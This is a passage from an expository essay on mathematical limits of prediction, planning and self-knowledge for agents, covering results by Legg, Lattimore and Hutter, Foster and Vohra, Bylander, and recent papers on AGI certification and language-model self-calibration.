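Legg also shows that a predictor of about this size is enough. Among the programs of up to *n* bits, some number *h* generate infinite sequences. The predictor has *h* written into it, which takes little more than *n* bits. To predict the next bit after the first *k*, it runs all the programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have produced *k* + 1 bits. It then picks one whose output matches the first *k* bits of the sequence and copies that program's next bit. Once *k* is large enough, only the *h*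 programs that never stop producing output can produce *k* + 1 bits, and the predictor makes no more mistakes. As with the thousand digits of Chaitin's constant, it is possible that nobody knows which program contains the right number.

These bounds apply to general predictors, but a narrow predictor can be much simpler than the sequence it predicts. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with 0s forever.

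The same argument applies to running time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. Every fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that another program can generate about as quickly. Legg adds that Gödel incompleteness also limits what mathematicians can prove about prediction algorithms beyond a moderate complexity.

### From predicting to acting

A predictor's guesses have no effect on the sequence, but an agent's actions can change what happens next. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, ask whether one policy could learn to do well in every computable environment. They consider environments that involve no chance and return an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. A reward at step *k* has a weight γₖ, which says how much the agent cares about that step. The weights are the *discount function*, and their sum from step *t* onwards,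 Γₜ, is always finite. The policy's *value* at step *t* is the weighted average of its future rewards:

V = (1/Γₜ) × Σ γₖrₖ, where the sum runs over all steps *k* from *t* onwards.

A policy that starts with no information about its environment cannot be optimal from the beginning, so Lattimore and Hutter consider only long-run performance. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero, which allows it to keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough.

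Their Theorem 8 has three parts:

1. If the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
2. No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
3. If γₖ = 1/(k(k+1)), no policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, whether or not the policy is computable.

The proof of part 2 is a diagonal construction. Suppose the only actions are "up" and "down", and let π be any computable policy. Define an environment that returns a reward of 1 if the action differs from the one π would take after the same history, and 0 otherwise. This environment is computable because π is. In it, π always gets 0, while a policy that always takes the opposite action gets 1 at every step. The best value is therefore 1 and π's value is 0 at every step, so the average gap is also 1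 and π is not even weakly optimal.

If the policy π always goes up, the environment built from it rewards going down. An agent that tried going down once would soon learn to keep doing it, but that agent has a different policy and fails in a different environment. This construction usually doesn't work for an incomputable policy, because the environment built from it won't be computable either.

The proof of part 1 is different and starts with an environment where going up gives a reward of ½ and going down gives nothing. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", where a long run is one that covers more than a quarter of the total weight of its future. A second environment is the same until the policy has stopped making these runs. After that, once an agent makes one long run of "down", every later "down" gives a reward of 1. The policy never makes that run,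 so it gets the same rewards as before and its value never rises above ½. A policy that always went down would have a value of at least ¾. The proof also covers incomputable policies, because the second environment depends only on when the policy stops making long runs of "down".

In part 3, the agent becomes more far-sighted as it gets older. With γₖ = 1/(k(k+1)), half the weight of the future at step *t* lies at step 2*t* or later. An environment can therefore withhold a large reward until the agent has chosen "down" at every step from some step *t* to step 2*t*, a run as long as its life so far. A policy that keeps making such runs lowers its average in environments without this reward, but one that eventually stops making them never finds the reward in environments that have it.

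Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an incomputable policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 under *geometric discounting*, where each step has a fixed fraction of the weight of the step before. The policy uses a list of environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits everything it has observed, except during bursts of exploration, when it chooses actions at random. At step *t* it starts a burst with probability 1/*t*, and the burst lasts about log *t* steps.

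### An agent that is strongly optimal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. They prove that, with probability 1, its value approaches the best available value in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. This result relies on different assumptions from part 1 of Theorem 8, which it seems to contradict.

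Inq chooses some of its actions at random, whereas Theorem 8 is about policies that always take the same action after the same history. Such a policy must either keep making explorations that lose reward forever or stop at some point, after which it may miss a hidden reward. A randomised policy can avoid both problems. For example, it can explore at step *t* with probability 1/*t*. This probability approaches zero, but the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so the policy still explores infinitely often.

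Inq assigns a probability to every computable environment and updates these probabilities as it observes. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected value. At other times it explores by following part of an "expedition", a plan for some number of steps that is expected to reveal as much as possible about which environment it is in. The probability of exploring rises with the amount Inq expects to learn from the expedition, up to a cap. Inq has only a finite amount to learn, so this probability eventually falls to zero.

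The proof also assumes a *bounded horizon*, meaning that the agent does not become more and more far-sighted. This excludes the discount function in part 3. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon could be strongly optimal in every computable environment. Inq is also incomputable, so it does not contradict part 2.

| Result | Kind of policy | Discounting | Can it be optimal in the limit? |
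|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 8, part 1 | Deterministic | Any computable discount function | Not strongly |
| Theorem 8, part 2 | Deterministic and computable | Any | Not even weakly |
| Theorem 8, part 3 | Deterministic | γₖ = 1/(k(k+1)) | Not even weakly |
| Lattimore and Hutter's exploring policy | Randomised and incomputable | Geometric | Weakly |
| Inq | Randomised and incomputable | Bounded horizon | Strongly |

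Inq would be computable if it only had to consider a finite list of environments. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Inq in simulated grids where one cell sometimes gives a reward. On a 20 × 20 grid, it did about as well as one earlier exploring agent and better than another. Lattimore and Hutter think a computable policy may be weakly optimal in some extremely large class of environments, though not in all computable ones.

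Being optimal in the limit is also weaker than it sounds, because these definitions compare a policy with the best that any policy could do from the agent's current position. An agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets nothing afterwards counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) assume that no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever. They prove that any event, including the agent's own destruction, will then with probability 1 either happen to a strongly optimal agent or become inaccessible to it. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world that could no longer destroy itself would have lost much of its normal capacity, so they call it incapacitated.

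### Does it help to toss a coin?

Legg's construction also works against predictors that use randomness in their guesses. A program can simulate the predictor, estimate how likely it is to guess 1, and output whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor's chance of being right at each step is then never much above ½.

The same method works against agents. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for whichever of two actions a randomised policy is less likely to take, and 0 for the other. The policy's value is then never much above ½, but an agent that always takes the rewarded action has a value of 1. The environment is computable if the policy's probabilities are, so no computable randomised policy is even weakly optimal in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter had left open whether one could be, though they thought it unlikely.

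A theorem by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra seems to suggest the opposite. It concerns a forecaster who announces the probability of rain each day. The forecaster is *calibrated* if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other probability announced.

A forecaster who doesn't randomise cannot guarantee calibration. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes Oakes' argument that any such forecasting program can fail. Suppose it rains whenever the program puts the chance of rain below 50%, and stays dry otherwise. The forecasts are then badly wrong in both cases. In 1998, Foster and Vohra published a proof that a forecaster who picks forecasts at random, with suitable probabilities, can be calibrated whatever the weather does. Several journals had rejected their paper on the grounds that the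 result could not be true, according to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022).

Hart gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker", who knows all past forecasts and past weather. The forecaster uses N evenly spaced forecasts, and the score after T days is

K = Σ (n(d)/T) × |a(d) − d|,

where the sum runs over the possible forecasts *d*, n(d) is the number of days with forecast *d*, and a(d) is the proportion of those days on which it rained. A calibrated forecaster has a score of zero.

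1. Suppose that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance. The forecaster can work out the true probability of rain each day and announce the nearest available forecast.
2. The rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the score. Chance variation in the weather adds at most ½√(N/T) on average, which is no more than 1/(2N) if T is at least N³.
3. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a reply with an expected score of at most 1/N.
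4. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that there is a single randomised strategy that achieves this against every strategy of the rainmaker.

With N = 10, for example, 1,000 days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 10%.

The last step goes from "for every strategy there is a reply" to "there is a reply that works for every strategy". This kind of step is usually invalid, as in the workshop example, but Hart explains that it is valid here because each player has finitely many deterministic strategies and may choose among them at random. It fails if either condition is missing. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, any number can be beaten but no number beats all others.

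Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, note that a forecaster cannot guarantee calibration if the adversary sees the result of the randomisation before choosing the weather. They also show that a forecaster does not need to randomise if it can announce a narrow interval, such as 30% to 31%, and be judged by whichever end is closer to the outcome. Mathematicians are still working out how slowly the total error can grow in the original game. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) reports that Foster and Vohra's upper bound on the total error over T days grows as T^(2/3). Dagan and colleagues recently improved on this bound but did not give a specific exponent below ⅔.

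Legg's program and Hart's rainmaker have much the same information. Both can have access to the probabilities behind each random choice, but not to its outcome. Legg's predictors fail and Foster and Vohra's forecasters succeed because the two tasks define success differently. On the sequence 101010…, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of a 1 at every step is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which bit comes next. Randomising prevents an adversary from making the forecasts systematically wrong, but it does not make individual guesses accurate.

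### Are these tasks unfair?

One might object that the environment in part 2 of Theorem 8 punishes the agent for being itself, since it rewards whatever the agent doesn't do. Decision theorists have discussed a similar complaint. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) informally calls a decision problem *fair* if it rewards and punishes agents only for their actions. Suppose someone scans Carl's brain, finds that he follows a particular decision theory, and punishes him for that. This would be unfair, and we would learn little from his loss about how good his theory is. The paper concedes that no decision theory is safe from this kind of treatment.

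Lattimore and Hutter's environment is fair by this definition. Its rewards depend only on the history of actions and rewards, so any two agents that behave identically get identical rewards, whatever programs they run. The policy π matters only when we choose which environment to look at. Legg's example is even clearer, because 101010… is an ordinary sequence that can be defined without referring to a predictor that repeats the last bit.

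A better objection is that such an environment may never come up. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the proof of part 2 provides only one environment for each policy, and that this environment is roughly as complex as the policy. They consider this a serious problem only in an adversarial world, which ours generally doesn't seem to be. The exception is an environment that contains another learning agent, because the two could enter an arms race in which each becomes increasingly complex.

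*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes adversaries who can read an agent's program. In one example, a researcher has written a computer virus that will cost a wealthy trading agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The virus would hurt the researcher too, so he will release it only if the agent's code shows that the agent would pay. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action only by what it causes. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an agent that follows this theory pays. The researcher can predict this, so he releases the virus, which he would not have done if the agent's code showed that it would refuse.

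The trading agent loses money because of what it would do, so the problem is fair in the sense above. It could have done better without changing its goal, by choosing a policy in advance and keeping to it. Committing to a policy does not help against the diagonal construction, because every computable policy has an environment in which it fails.

Soares and Fallenstein also ask what it means for a deterministic agent to have been able to act differently. They argue that if the environment contains a copy of the agent's algorithm, anyone who imagines the algorithm giving a different output must imagine the copy's output changing too. Suppose an environment runs a copy of π and rewards an action the copy does not choose. On their view, no output of π would earn the reward, because the copy's output would always match it. Only agents that run a different algorithm can get the value of 1. So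 it is misleading to say that π missed a reward it could have had, but π still fails at something other agents can do.

### A game that no program can always win

The tasks so far each defeat a particular agent, but the no-agent claim needs a single task that defeats every agent. An easy way to get one is to combine many tasks, as in "do well in every computable environment", but Michael Rabin found a more natural example, a game, in 1957. *Undecidable problems* (2012), a survey, describes a three-move version of the game and gives a short proof.

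The game relies on a *simple set*, a kind of set Emil Post constructed in 1944. A program can list all the members of a simple set S. Infinitely many whole numbers are outside S, but no program can list infinitely many of them without also listing some members of S. Let *g* be a computable function whose outputs are exactly the members of S.

1. Player A chooses a whole number x₁.
2. Player B sees x₁ and chooses a whole number x₂.
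3. Player A sees both numbers and chooses a whole number x₃. A wins if x₁ + x₂ = g(x₃), and otherwise B wins.

A winning strategy for B is to find a number *t* outside S that is larger than x₁ and play x₂ = t − x₁. The sum is then *t*, which *g* never outputs, so A cannot win.

But no program can carry out a winning strategy for B. Suppose a program computed a winning reply w(x₁) to every opening x₁. Each sum x₁ + w(x₁) would be outside S, since otherwise A could win. The sums would include infinitely many different numbers, because each is at least as large as x₁. A program could therefore go through all the openings and list infinitely many numbers outside S, which is impossible.

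Although checking who has won is easy, every computable player in B's position loses to some opening. That opening can differ from one player to another. For any particular opening, some program contains a winning reply and plays it, so no single round is a task that every computable agent fails.

Combining the openings into a single environment establishes a no-agent claim for deterministic computable agents. The opponent opens with 0, then 1, then 2 and so on, while continuing to search for winning third moves in all the earlier rounds. The agent succeeds if the opponent never finds one. This environment is computable, and an incomputable policy succeeds in it by always choosing a sum outside S. Any deterministic computable agent that answers every opening eventually loses a round, for the reason above.

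Randomness can help an agent here, unlike in Legg's construction. Post's method adds at most one number to S for each program on a list, and a small change to it makes S very sparse, with at most 20 members below a million. An agent that replies to a small opening with a random number below a million will then almost certainly produce a sum outside S. If it draws from a rapidly growing range in later rounds, it has a good chance of never losing. So for some simple sets, the limit applies to computable agents that follow fixed rules but not to those that can toss coins.

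### Where the goal comes in

None of these proofs uses the agent's goal. Legg's predictors are programs that turn strings into bits, and they need not have goals. In Rabin's game, the impossibility comes from B's replies being computable, whatever B's reasons for choosing them. Part 2 of Theorem 8 treats the agent only as a function from histories to actions, so the same proof applies to a policy that pursues paperclips for 100 steps and staples afterwards.

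The discount function is the closest thing to a goal in these results, and it affects which kinds of optimality are possible. But it is part of the standard for judging the policy, and the proofs never assume that the policy was designed to meet that standard. For example, a policy that always predicts a repeat of the last bit gets every bit of 101010… wrong, whether or not the machine running it has a goal and whatever that goal is.

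## Can an agent find out in advance whether it can reach its goal?

Suppose a door stays shut while a computer runs a program P, and opens if P halts. An agent has the full text of P, and its goal is to walk through the door.

No program can determine, for every door of this kind, whether the agent can reach its goal. The agent can get through exactly when P halts, so such a program would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The self-knowledge claim is therefore true of these doors as a class, though for any particular door some program prints the right answer.

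But the agent doesn't need to know whether P halts. It can wait, and walk through the door if it opens. This policy succeeds if P halts, and every policy fails if P never halts, so waiting works whenever success is possible. Therefore "the agent cannot know whether it will succeed" does not imply "the agent cannot succeed".

Waiting is such a good policy because the agent loses nothing by it. Suppose instead that there is enough wire for ten paperclips behind the door and enough for one on a bench outside, and that the door locks for good once the agent goes to the bench. A paperclip maximiser with unlimited patience should wait if P halts and go to the bench if it doesn't. No computable policy gets this right for every P. If one did, we could find out whether any P halts by simulating the agent and P together until either P halted or the agent went to the bench, since one of these would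 always happen. So when an agent can lose something by waiting and cannot predict whether it will succeed, it will sometimes get less than it could have. This is an every-agent claim, meaning that every computable agent fails for some P. No single P defeats all of them, because for any given P either "always wait" or "go to the bench" is the right policy.

### Planning when nothing is left to chance

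The door is a small planning problem. Computer scientists have shown that how hard it is to tell whether a plan exists depends heavily on what the problem may contain. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied one of the simplest kinds of planning problem, written in a notation called STRIPS. In the propositional form of STRIPS, a finite list of true-or-false conditions describes the world. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Bylander asked how hard it is to determine whether any sequence of actions leads from the initial state to the goal.

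This question is decidable. With *n* conditions there are at most 2^n states, and a plan that returns to an earlier state can leave out the loop. The shortest plan therefore has fewer than 2^n steps, so a program can check every possibility. With 100 conditions, however, there are about 10^30 states.

Bylander proved that the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which means that it is among the hardest problems a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This much memory is enough because a program can search for a long plan by trying every state as the halfway point and searching for each half the same way, one after the other, reusing the same memory. Since each division halves the length, the program never stores more than about *n* states at once. To show that the problem is this hard in general, Bylander translated Turing machines with limited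 tape into planning problems, with actions for the machine's possible steps. A plan then exists exactly when the machine reaches a certain state, much as in the door example.

The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. It becomes easier if actions can only make conditions true and never false. Every useful step then makes another condition true, so no plan needs more steps than there are conditions. Finding the plan can still be hard, because making one condition true may block an action that needs it to be false. If actions have no preconditions, a program can quickly tell whether a plan exists. According to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026), nobody has established exactly how hard the problem is when each action has one precondition and one postcondition.

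An agent can also know that it will reach its goal without knowing the best way to do it. Bylander mentions the blocks world, where an agent has to rearrange stacks of blocks. It can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, but finding the shortest plan is much harder.

Undecidability appears when the number of possible situations is infinite. David Chapman proved that planning is undecidable for TWEAK, a planner whose actions can introduce new objects. Bylander reports that later work by Erol and colleagues traced this to the unlimited supply of names for objects. In *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, Achilleos (2026) proves that plan existence is also undecidable in *epistemic planning*, where actions change what agents know and the goal is a statement about their knowledge. This holds even if actions change only knowledge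 and their preconditions never involve what one agent knows about another's knowledge.

### Planning under uncertainty

Chance can make planning undecidable even when the world has finitely many states. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no program can always determine whether any plan has a probability of success above a given threshold, such as 80%. This holds even for an agent that observes nothing while it acts, so that its plan is a list of actions.

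The argument adapts an earlier result about *probabilistic finite automata*. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a string of letters. After each letter it moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. No program can always determine whether some string leaves the automaton in an accepting state with a probability above a given threshold. If we treat letters as actions, strings as plans and accepting states as the goal, the question becomes whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above that threshold.

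An agent that cannot see which state it is in has to work with the probability of each one. Even with finitely many states, there are infinitely many combinations of probabilities, and a plan can keep producing new ones without ever repeating any. Cutting out loops therefore no longer limits the plan's length. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) makes the same point, that the problem has an infinite horizon unless the plan's length is limited in advance.

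Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable*, shows that the question remains undecidable for one fixed automaton with 11 states, where only the probabilities of the starting states vary. In the corresponding planning problem, the goal, the set of actions and the rules for what the actions do are all fixed.

As with the door, an agent can still do well without an answer. If the probabilities are fractions, a program can calculate exactly how likely any plan is to succeed. The agent can check plans in order of length and carry out the first one whose chance of success is above the threshold. It will find such a plan if one exists, and otherwise it will search forever.

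Rough answers are no easier to get in general. Madani and colleagues extend their result to approximations, so the question can remain undecidable even if someone guarantees that either some plan succeeds at least 99% of the time or no plan succeeds more than 1% of the time. Several restrictions do help:

- **A finite horizon.** If a plan can have at most 20 steps and there are three actions to choose from at each step, there are about 3.5 billion plans of the full length, and a program can check them all.
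- **Full observation.** If the agent always sees the current state and the problem lists every state explicitly, a program can find a good policy in polynomial time by linear programming, as *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* explains. A compact description of the states makes this harder but still decidable. The problem is then complete for exponential time, according to *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, or PSPACE-complete for plans of polynomial length.
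- **A demand for certainty.** If the plan must succeed with probability 1, only the set of states the agent could be in matters, and there are finitely many such sets.
- **Discounting.** Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step has 90% of the weight of the one before. Everything after the first 100 steps then has less than 0.003% of the total weight, so a program can estimate the best achievable value very closely by considering only those steps. Whether that value exceeds an exact threshold is still undecidable in general.

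### A predictor whose power nobody can prove

An agent might also ask how good its own methods are. Legg proved a limit on this for sequence predictors. Take any consistent formal system F that can express statements of the form "*p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*". Legg's theorem is that, once *n* is larger than some number *m*, F cannot prove any of the true statements of this form. The proof resembles Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's first theorem:

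1. Choose *n*, and write a program that goes through all the proofs in F until it finds one showing that some predictor *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. The program then prints *p* and halts.
2. This program is short. It contains a description of F, some code for the search and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits.
3. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of *p*, so *p* would have low complexity.
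4. But any predictor this general has a complexity of about *n* or more, as explained above. For large *n* this is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds.

For example, if *n* is a million, writing it down takes about 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 1,000 bits, the whole program is about 1,020 bits long, far too short to describe a predictor that needs about a million. Legg estimates that *m* would be on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. The last step assumes that what F proves about *p* is true, which is a slightly stronger assumption than F's consistency, which is all that Legg's statement of the theorem requires.

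The theorem limits what F can prove about a predictor, but it does not limit how well the predictor performs. Legg's general predictor, which has the correct value of *h* written into it, learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* whether or not anyone can prove that it does. Someone could add the value of *h* to F as an axiom and then prove that the predictor works, but that axiom would supply about *n* bits of information that F lacked.

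This limit depends on sequences that are too slow for anyone to compute in practice. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program produces the first *k* bits in fewer than 2^k steps once *k* is large enough, and proves in a few lines that it works.

Legg extends the conclusion to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. He concludes that we cannot discover extremely powerful learning algorithms through mathematics, and that developing them must at some point become mainly experimental. "Discover" is a little strong, because someone could write down a powerful algorithm without being able to prove its power. An agent that cannot prove how powerful its methods are could still test them on problems whose answers it can check.

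### Can an agent certify its own generality?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that no agent can certify that it is an AGI. The paper's agents and tasks are much like those defined earlier, except that a function that scores the completed history replaces each task's condition for success. A budget limits an agent's computation, memory, samples, time and use of tools.

An agent counts as an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget. It must satisfy nine axioms. For example, it must perform well enough on most tasks drawn from the distribution, benefit from experience with earlier tasks, and report confidence that matches how often it succeeds.

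By Theorem 7.1 in the paper, no program given an agent's description can correctly decide, for every agent within the budget, whether it is an AGI. The theorem assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions from which a program can simulate them, and that some but not all agents within the budget satisfy the axioms. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies because being an AGI depends only on an agent's behaviour. Majumdar infers that no agent can contain a procedure that decides this for every agent, and concludes that plans for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce better versions of themselves, are ill-posed if they rely on an agent certifying its own generality.

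Even if the theorem is correct, this conclusion is too strong. A procedure that fails for some agents may still work for the agent that contains it, and perhaps for a whole family of possible successors. It could also approve only the agents it can prove to be general and leave the others undecided. The axiom about confidence requires an AGI to predict its success on individual tasks fairly well, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

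The proof also has a gap. Rice's theorem is about all programs, including those that run forever, but Majumdar's agents must stay within a budget. The proof of Rice's theorem constructs programs that first run an arbitrary program M. If M runs for a billion years before halting, the constructed program exceeds the budget, so it is not one of Majumdar's agents.

A fixed budget can make the question decidable. Suppose the budget limits the total number of computing steps, and only finitely many observations and actions are possible at each step. An agent can then read only a limited number of observations and toss a limited number of coins, so agents within the budget can behave in only finitely many ways. A program could work out how a given agent behaves and look up the result in a finite table that shows which kinds of behaviour satisfy the axioms. Decidability requires only that a correct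 table exists, even if nobody knows how to fill it in. The paper would need a different assumption to get undecidability, such as a budget that grows without limit as tasks get larger.

The theorem doesn't assume that the agent has a fixed goal. The tasks' scoring functions specify the goals, and one of the axioms requires an AGI to pursue goals drawn at random from a range. A repaired proof would apply equally to an agent that took up a new goal every day.

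### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that an AI system cannot have all three of the properties in their title. They consider systems that either answer a question or abstain by answering "don't know", and define the properties as follows:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
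- A group of people *trusts* a system if they all assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof is a diagonal construction, and one version uses the door. Let A be a deterministic AI system, and let the door's program P query A on whether the door will ever open. If A outputs that the door will stay shut, P halts and the door opens. Otherwise, P runs forever.

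If A is accurate, it cannot answer that the door will stay shut, because the door would then open, or that the door will open, because it would then stay shut. So A has to abstain, and the door stays shut. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that the door will never open. They have solved a problem that A cannot, so A does not have human-level reasoning.

A's inability to answer doesn't stop any agent from getting through this door, because the door never opens. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that always finish, in which the program provably halts but A cannot tell that it will. They turn the program into a planning problem, with each stage of its run as a state and each step as a move. A fails at this problem as they define it, because the task is to produce a plan or prove that there is none. But the program is deterministic, so each state has only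 one move to the next. An agent that kept making the only available move would reach the goal without knowing in advance that it could.

Their results also cover finite problems. For any time limit T, there is a program for which A must run for nearly T steps to determine correctly whether the program halts within T steps. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program doesn't halt within that limit. A time limit therefore makes such questions decidable, but not always quick to answer.

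Allowing A to make some mistakes doesn't remove the limit. In another version, unless A always abstains on a given program, its probability of answering "halts" must be within 0.25 of the probability that the program really halts, and likewise for "does not halt". If A always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99% but on which A always abstains. The 0.25 requirement is much stricter than the calibration that Foster and Vohra's forecasters achieve, because it applies to each program separately instead of to averages over many forecasts.

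The theorem doesn't show that humans are better reasoners than machines in general. As in Lucas's argument, the human proof depends on an extra assumption, here that A is accurate. Another program that made this assumption could give the same proof. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not claiming human reasoning is strictly superior, and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that developers could extend A to handle the troublesome program, but the same construction would then produce a new program that the extended system couldn't handle.

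The proof does not involve goals. A is a program that receives questions and returns answers, and the construction works whatever A's goals are and whether or not they change during the computation.

### How well do language models predict their own success?

None of these results prevents an agent from making good estimates on the tasks it meets. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its overall success rate, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. In another experiment, models received nine contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one, gaining $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model had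 a 50% chance of being able to do each one. A model that predicted its success perfectly would average 50 cents per contract, while one that accepted every contract would average nothing. Over 512 such sequences, GPT 4.1 made almost no profit, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. All the models stayed overconfident, even after seeing their failures. The models' decisions in this experiment were roughly rational given their estimates, so their poor results came mainly from overestimating their chances. On a set of 500 longer software tasks, only four of ten models were significantly better at judging their success after submitting their work than after the first step. The newest models in the study were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers expect that calibration could improve rapidly in later ones.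 Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested a related ability by asking models to list everything they knew about a topic, and found that all the models tested showed some grasp of how much they knew once they were large enough.

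## Can an agent predict its own choices and trust its own reasoning?

What an agent achieves depends partly on what it will choose, so to forecast its success it has to forecast its own decisions. In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers argued that this is sometimes logically impossible, however much the agent knows. Logicians have a related result about whether a reasoner can prove that its own proofs are reliable.

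### Predictions that the agent hears

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine cannot always predict its own future states, even in a deterministic world. One of his reasons was that a machine can never have a complete and up-to-date description of itself, because recording the description changes the machine. Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that a forecast of someone's choice describes a brain that has not yet accepted the forecast, so it may stop being accurate once the person believes it. In 1965, Michael Scriven imagined a person who wants to prove the predictor wrong.

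Suppose a predictor tells the workshop machine which box it will open. There are only four ways in which the machine's choice can depend on what it hears:

| The machine's rule | Told "left" | Told "right" | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open the left box | left | left | "left" |
| Always open the right box | right | right | "right" |
| Go along with the prediction | left | right | both |
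| Defy the prediction | right | left | neither |

Only the defiant machine makes a correct announcement impossible. A machine that goes along with predictions makes every announcement true. The argument therefore works only if the agent is disposed to defy predictions, and a paperclip maximiser is not, unless defying them leads to more paperclips. If it knows that the wire is on the left, it opens the left box whatever prediction it hears.

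A predictor can correctly predict even a machine that defies every prediction it hears, by keeping the real prediction hidden. The predictor can announce "left" and write "right" in a sealed envelope. Scriven tried to rule this out by giving the agent the same information and computing power as the predictor, so that it could work out what was in the envelope and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the two cannot both have enough time, because each has to finish a calculation that covers the other's.

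In all these cases, the failure is the predictor's. If a customer pays the machine in wire for defying announcements, it earns the wire every time. A machine that has to announce its own choice correctly can say "left" and then open the left box. The task becomes impossible only if the machine must also do the opposite of what it announces, in which case no agent can do it, whatever its goal.

### How long does it take to predict a decision?

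In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) tries to make Popper's and MacKay's suggestions mathematically precise. He treats any decision-maker as a Turing machine that receives a question and answers yes, answers no or never answers. The halting theorem implies that no program can predict every decision of every such machine.

Real decisions have deadlines, as *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes in restating the argument. Lloyd therefore also considers deciders with a time limit T, which can grow with the length of the input, and counts a missing answer at the deadline as a no. A program can then predict every decision by running the decider until the deadline. Lloyd uses the diagonal construction to show that no program can always do this faster. Suppose a program *f* could work out, within the time limit, how any decider answers any question. A decider *g* could use *f* to find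 out how decider number *k* would answer question number *k*, and give the opposite answer before the deadline. Then *f* would be wrong about *g*'s answer to the question with *g*'s own number.

Any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves. Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel their choices are open until they have made them.

The proof shows only that any method that works for every decider is sometimes slow. Lloyd's stronger claim, that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider did, doesn't follow. If a machine counts to a billion and then opens the left box, anyone who reads its program can predict the outcome at once. Lloyd used to study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time and then always order the chile rellenos, and his wife knew beforehand what he would have. The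 theorem is also about computing steps, not seconds, so a faster computer running a copy of the decider could finish first.

For most tasks, an agent loses little if it can't predict its choice before making it. Long plans need some self-prediction, but it can be rough. A machine that orders wire for next month needs to know that it will still want paperclips then, and a fixed goal makes that easier to predict.

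### Two machines that predict each other

David Wolpert's *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) gives a limit on prediction that doesn't depend on computation. Wolpert defines an *inference device* as anything with a setting that determines which question it addresses and a yes-or-no conclusion. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setting guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" Wolpert proved that two devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions if every setting of one can occur together with every setting of the other.

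For example, suppose machines A and B each show a yes by switching on a lamp.

1. If A can infer B's conclusion, A has a setting for "Is B's lamp on?" With this setting, A's lamp is on exactly when B's is on.
2. If B can infer A's conclusion, B has a setting for "Is A's lamp off?" With this setting, B's lamp is on exactly when A's is off.
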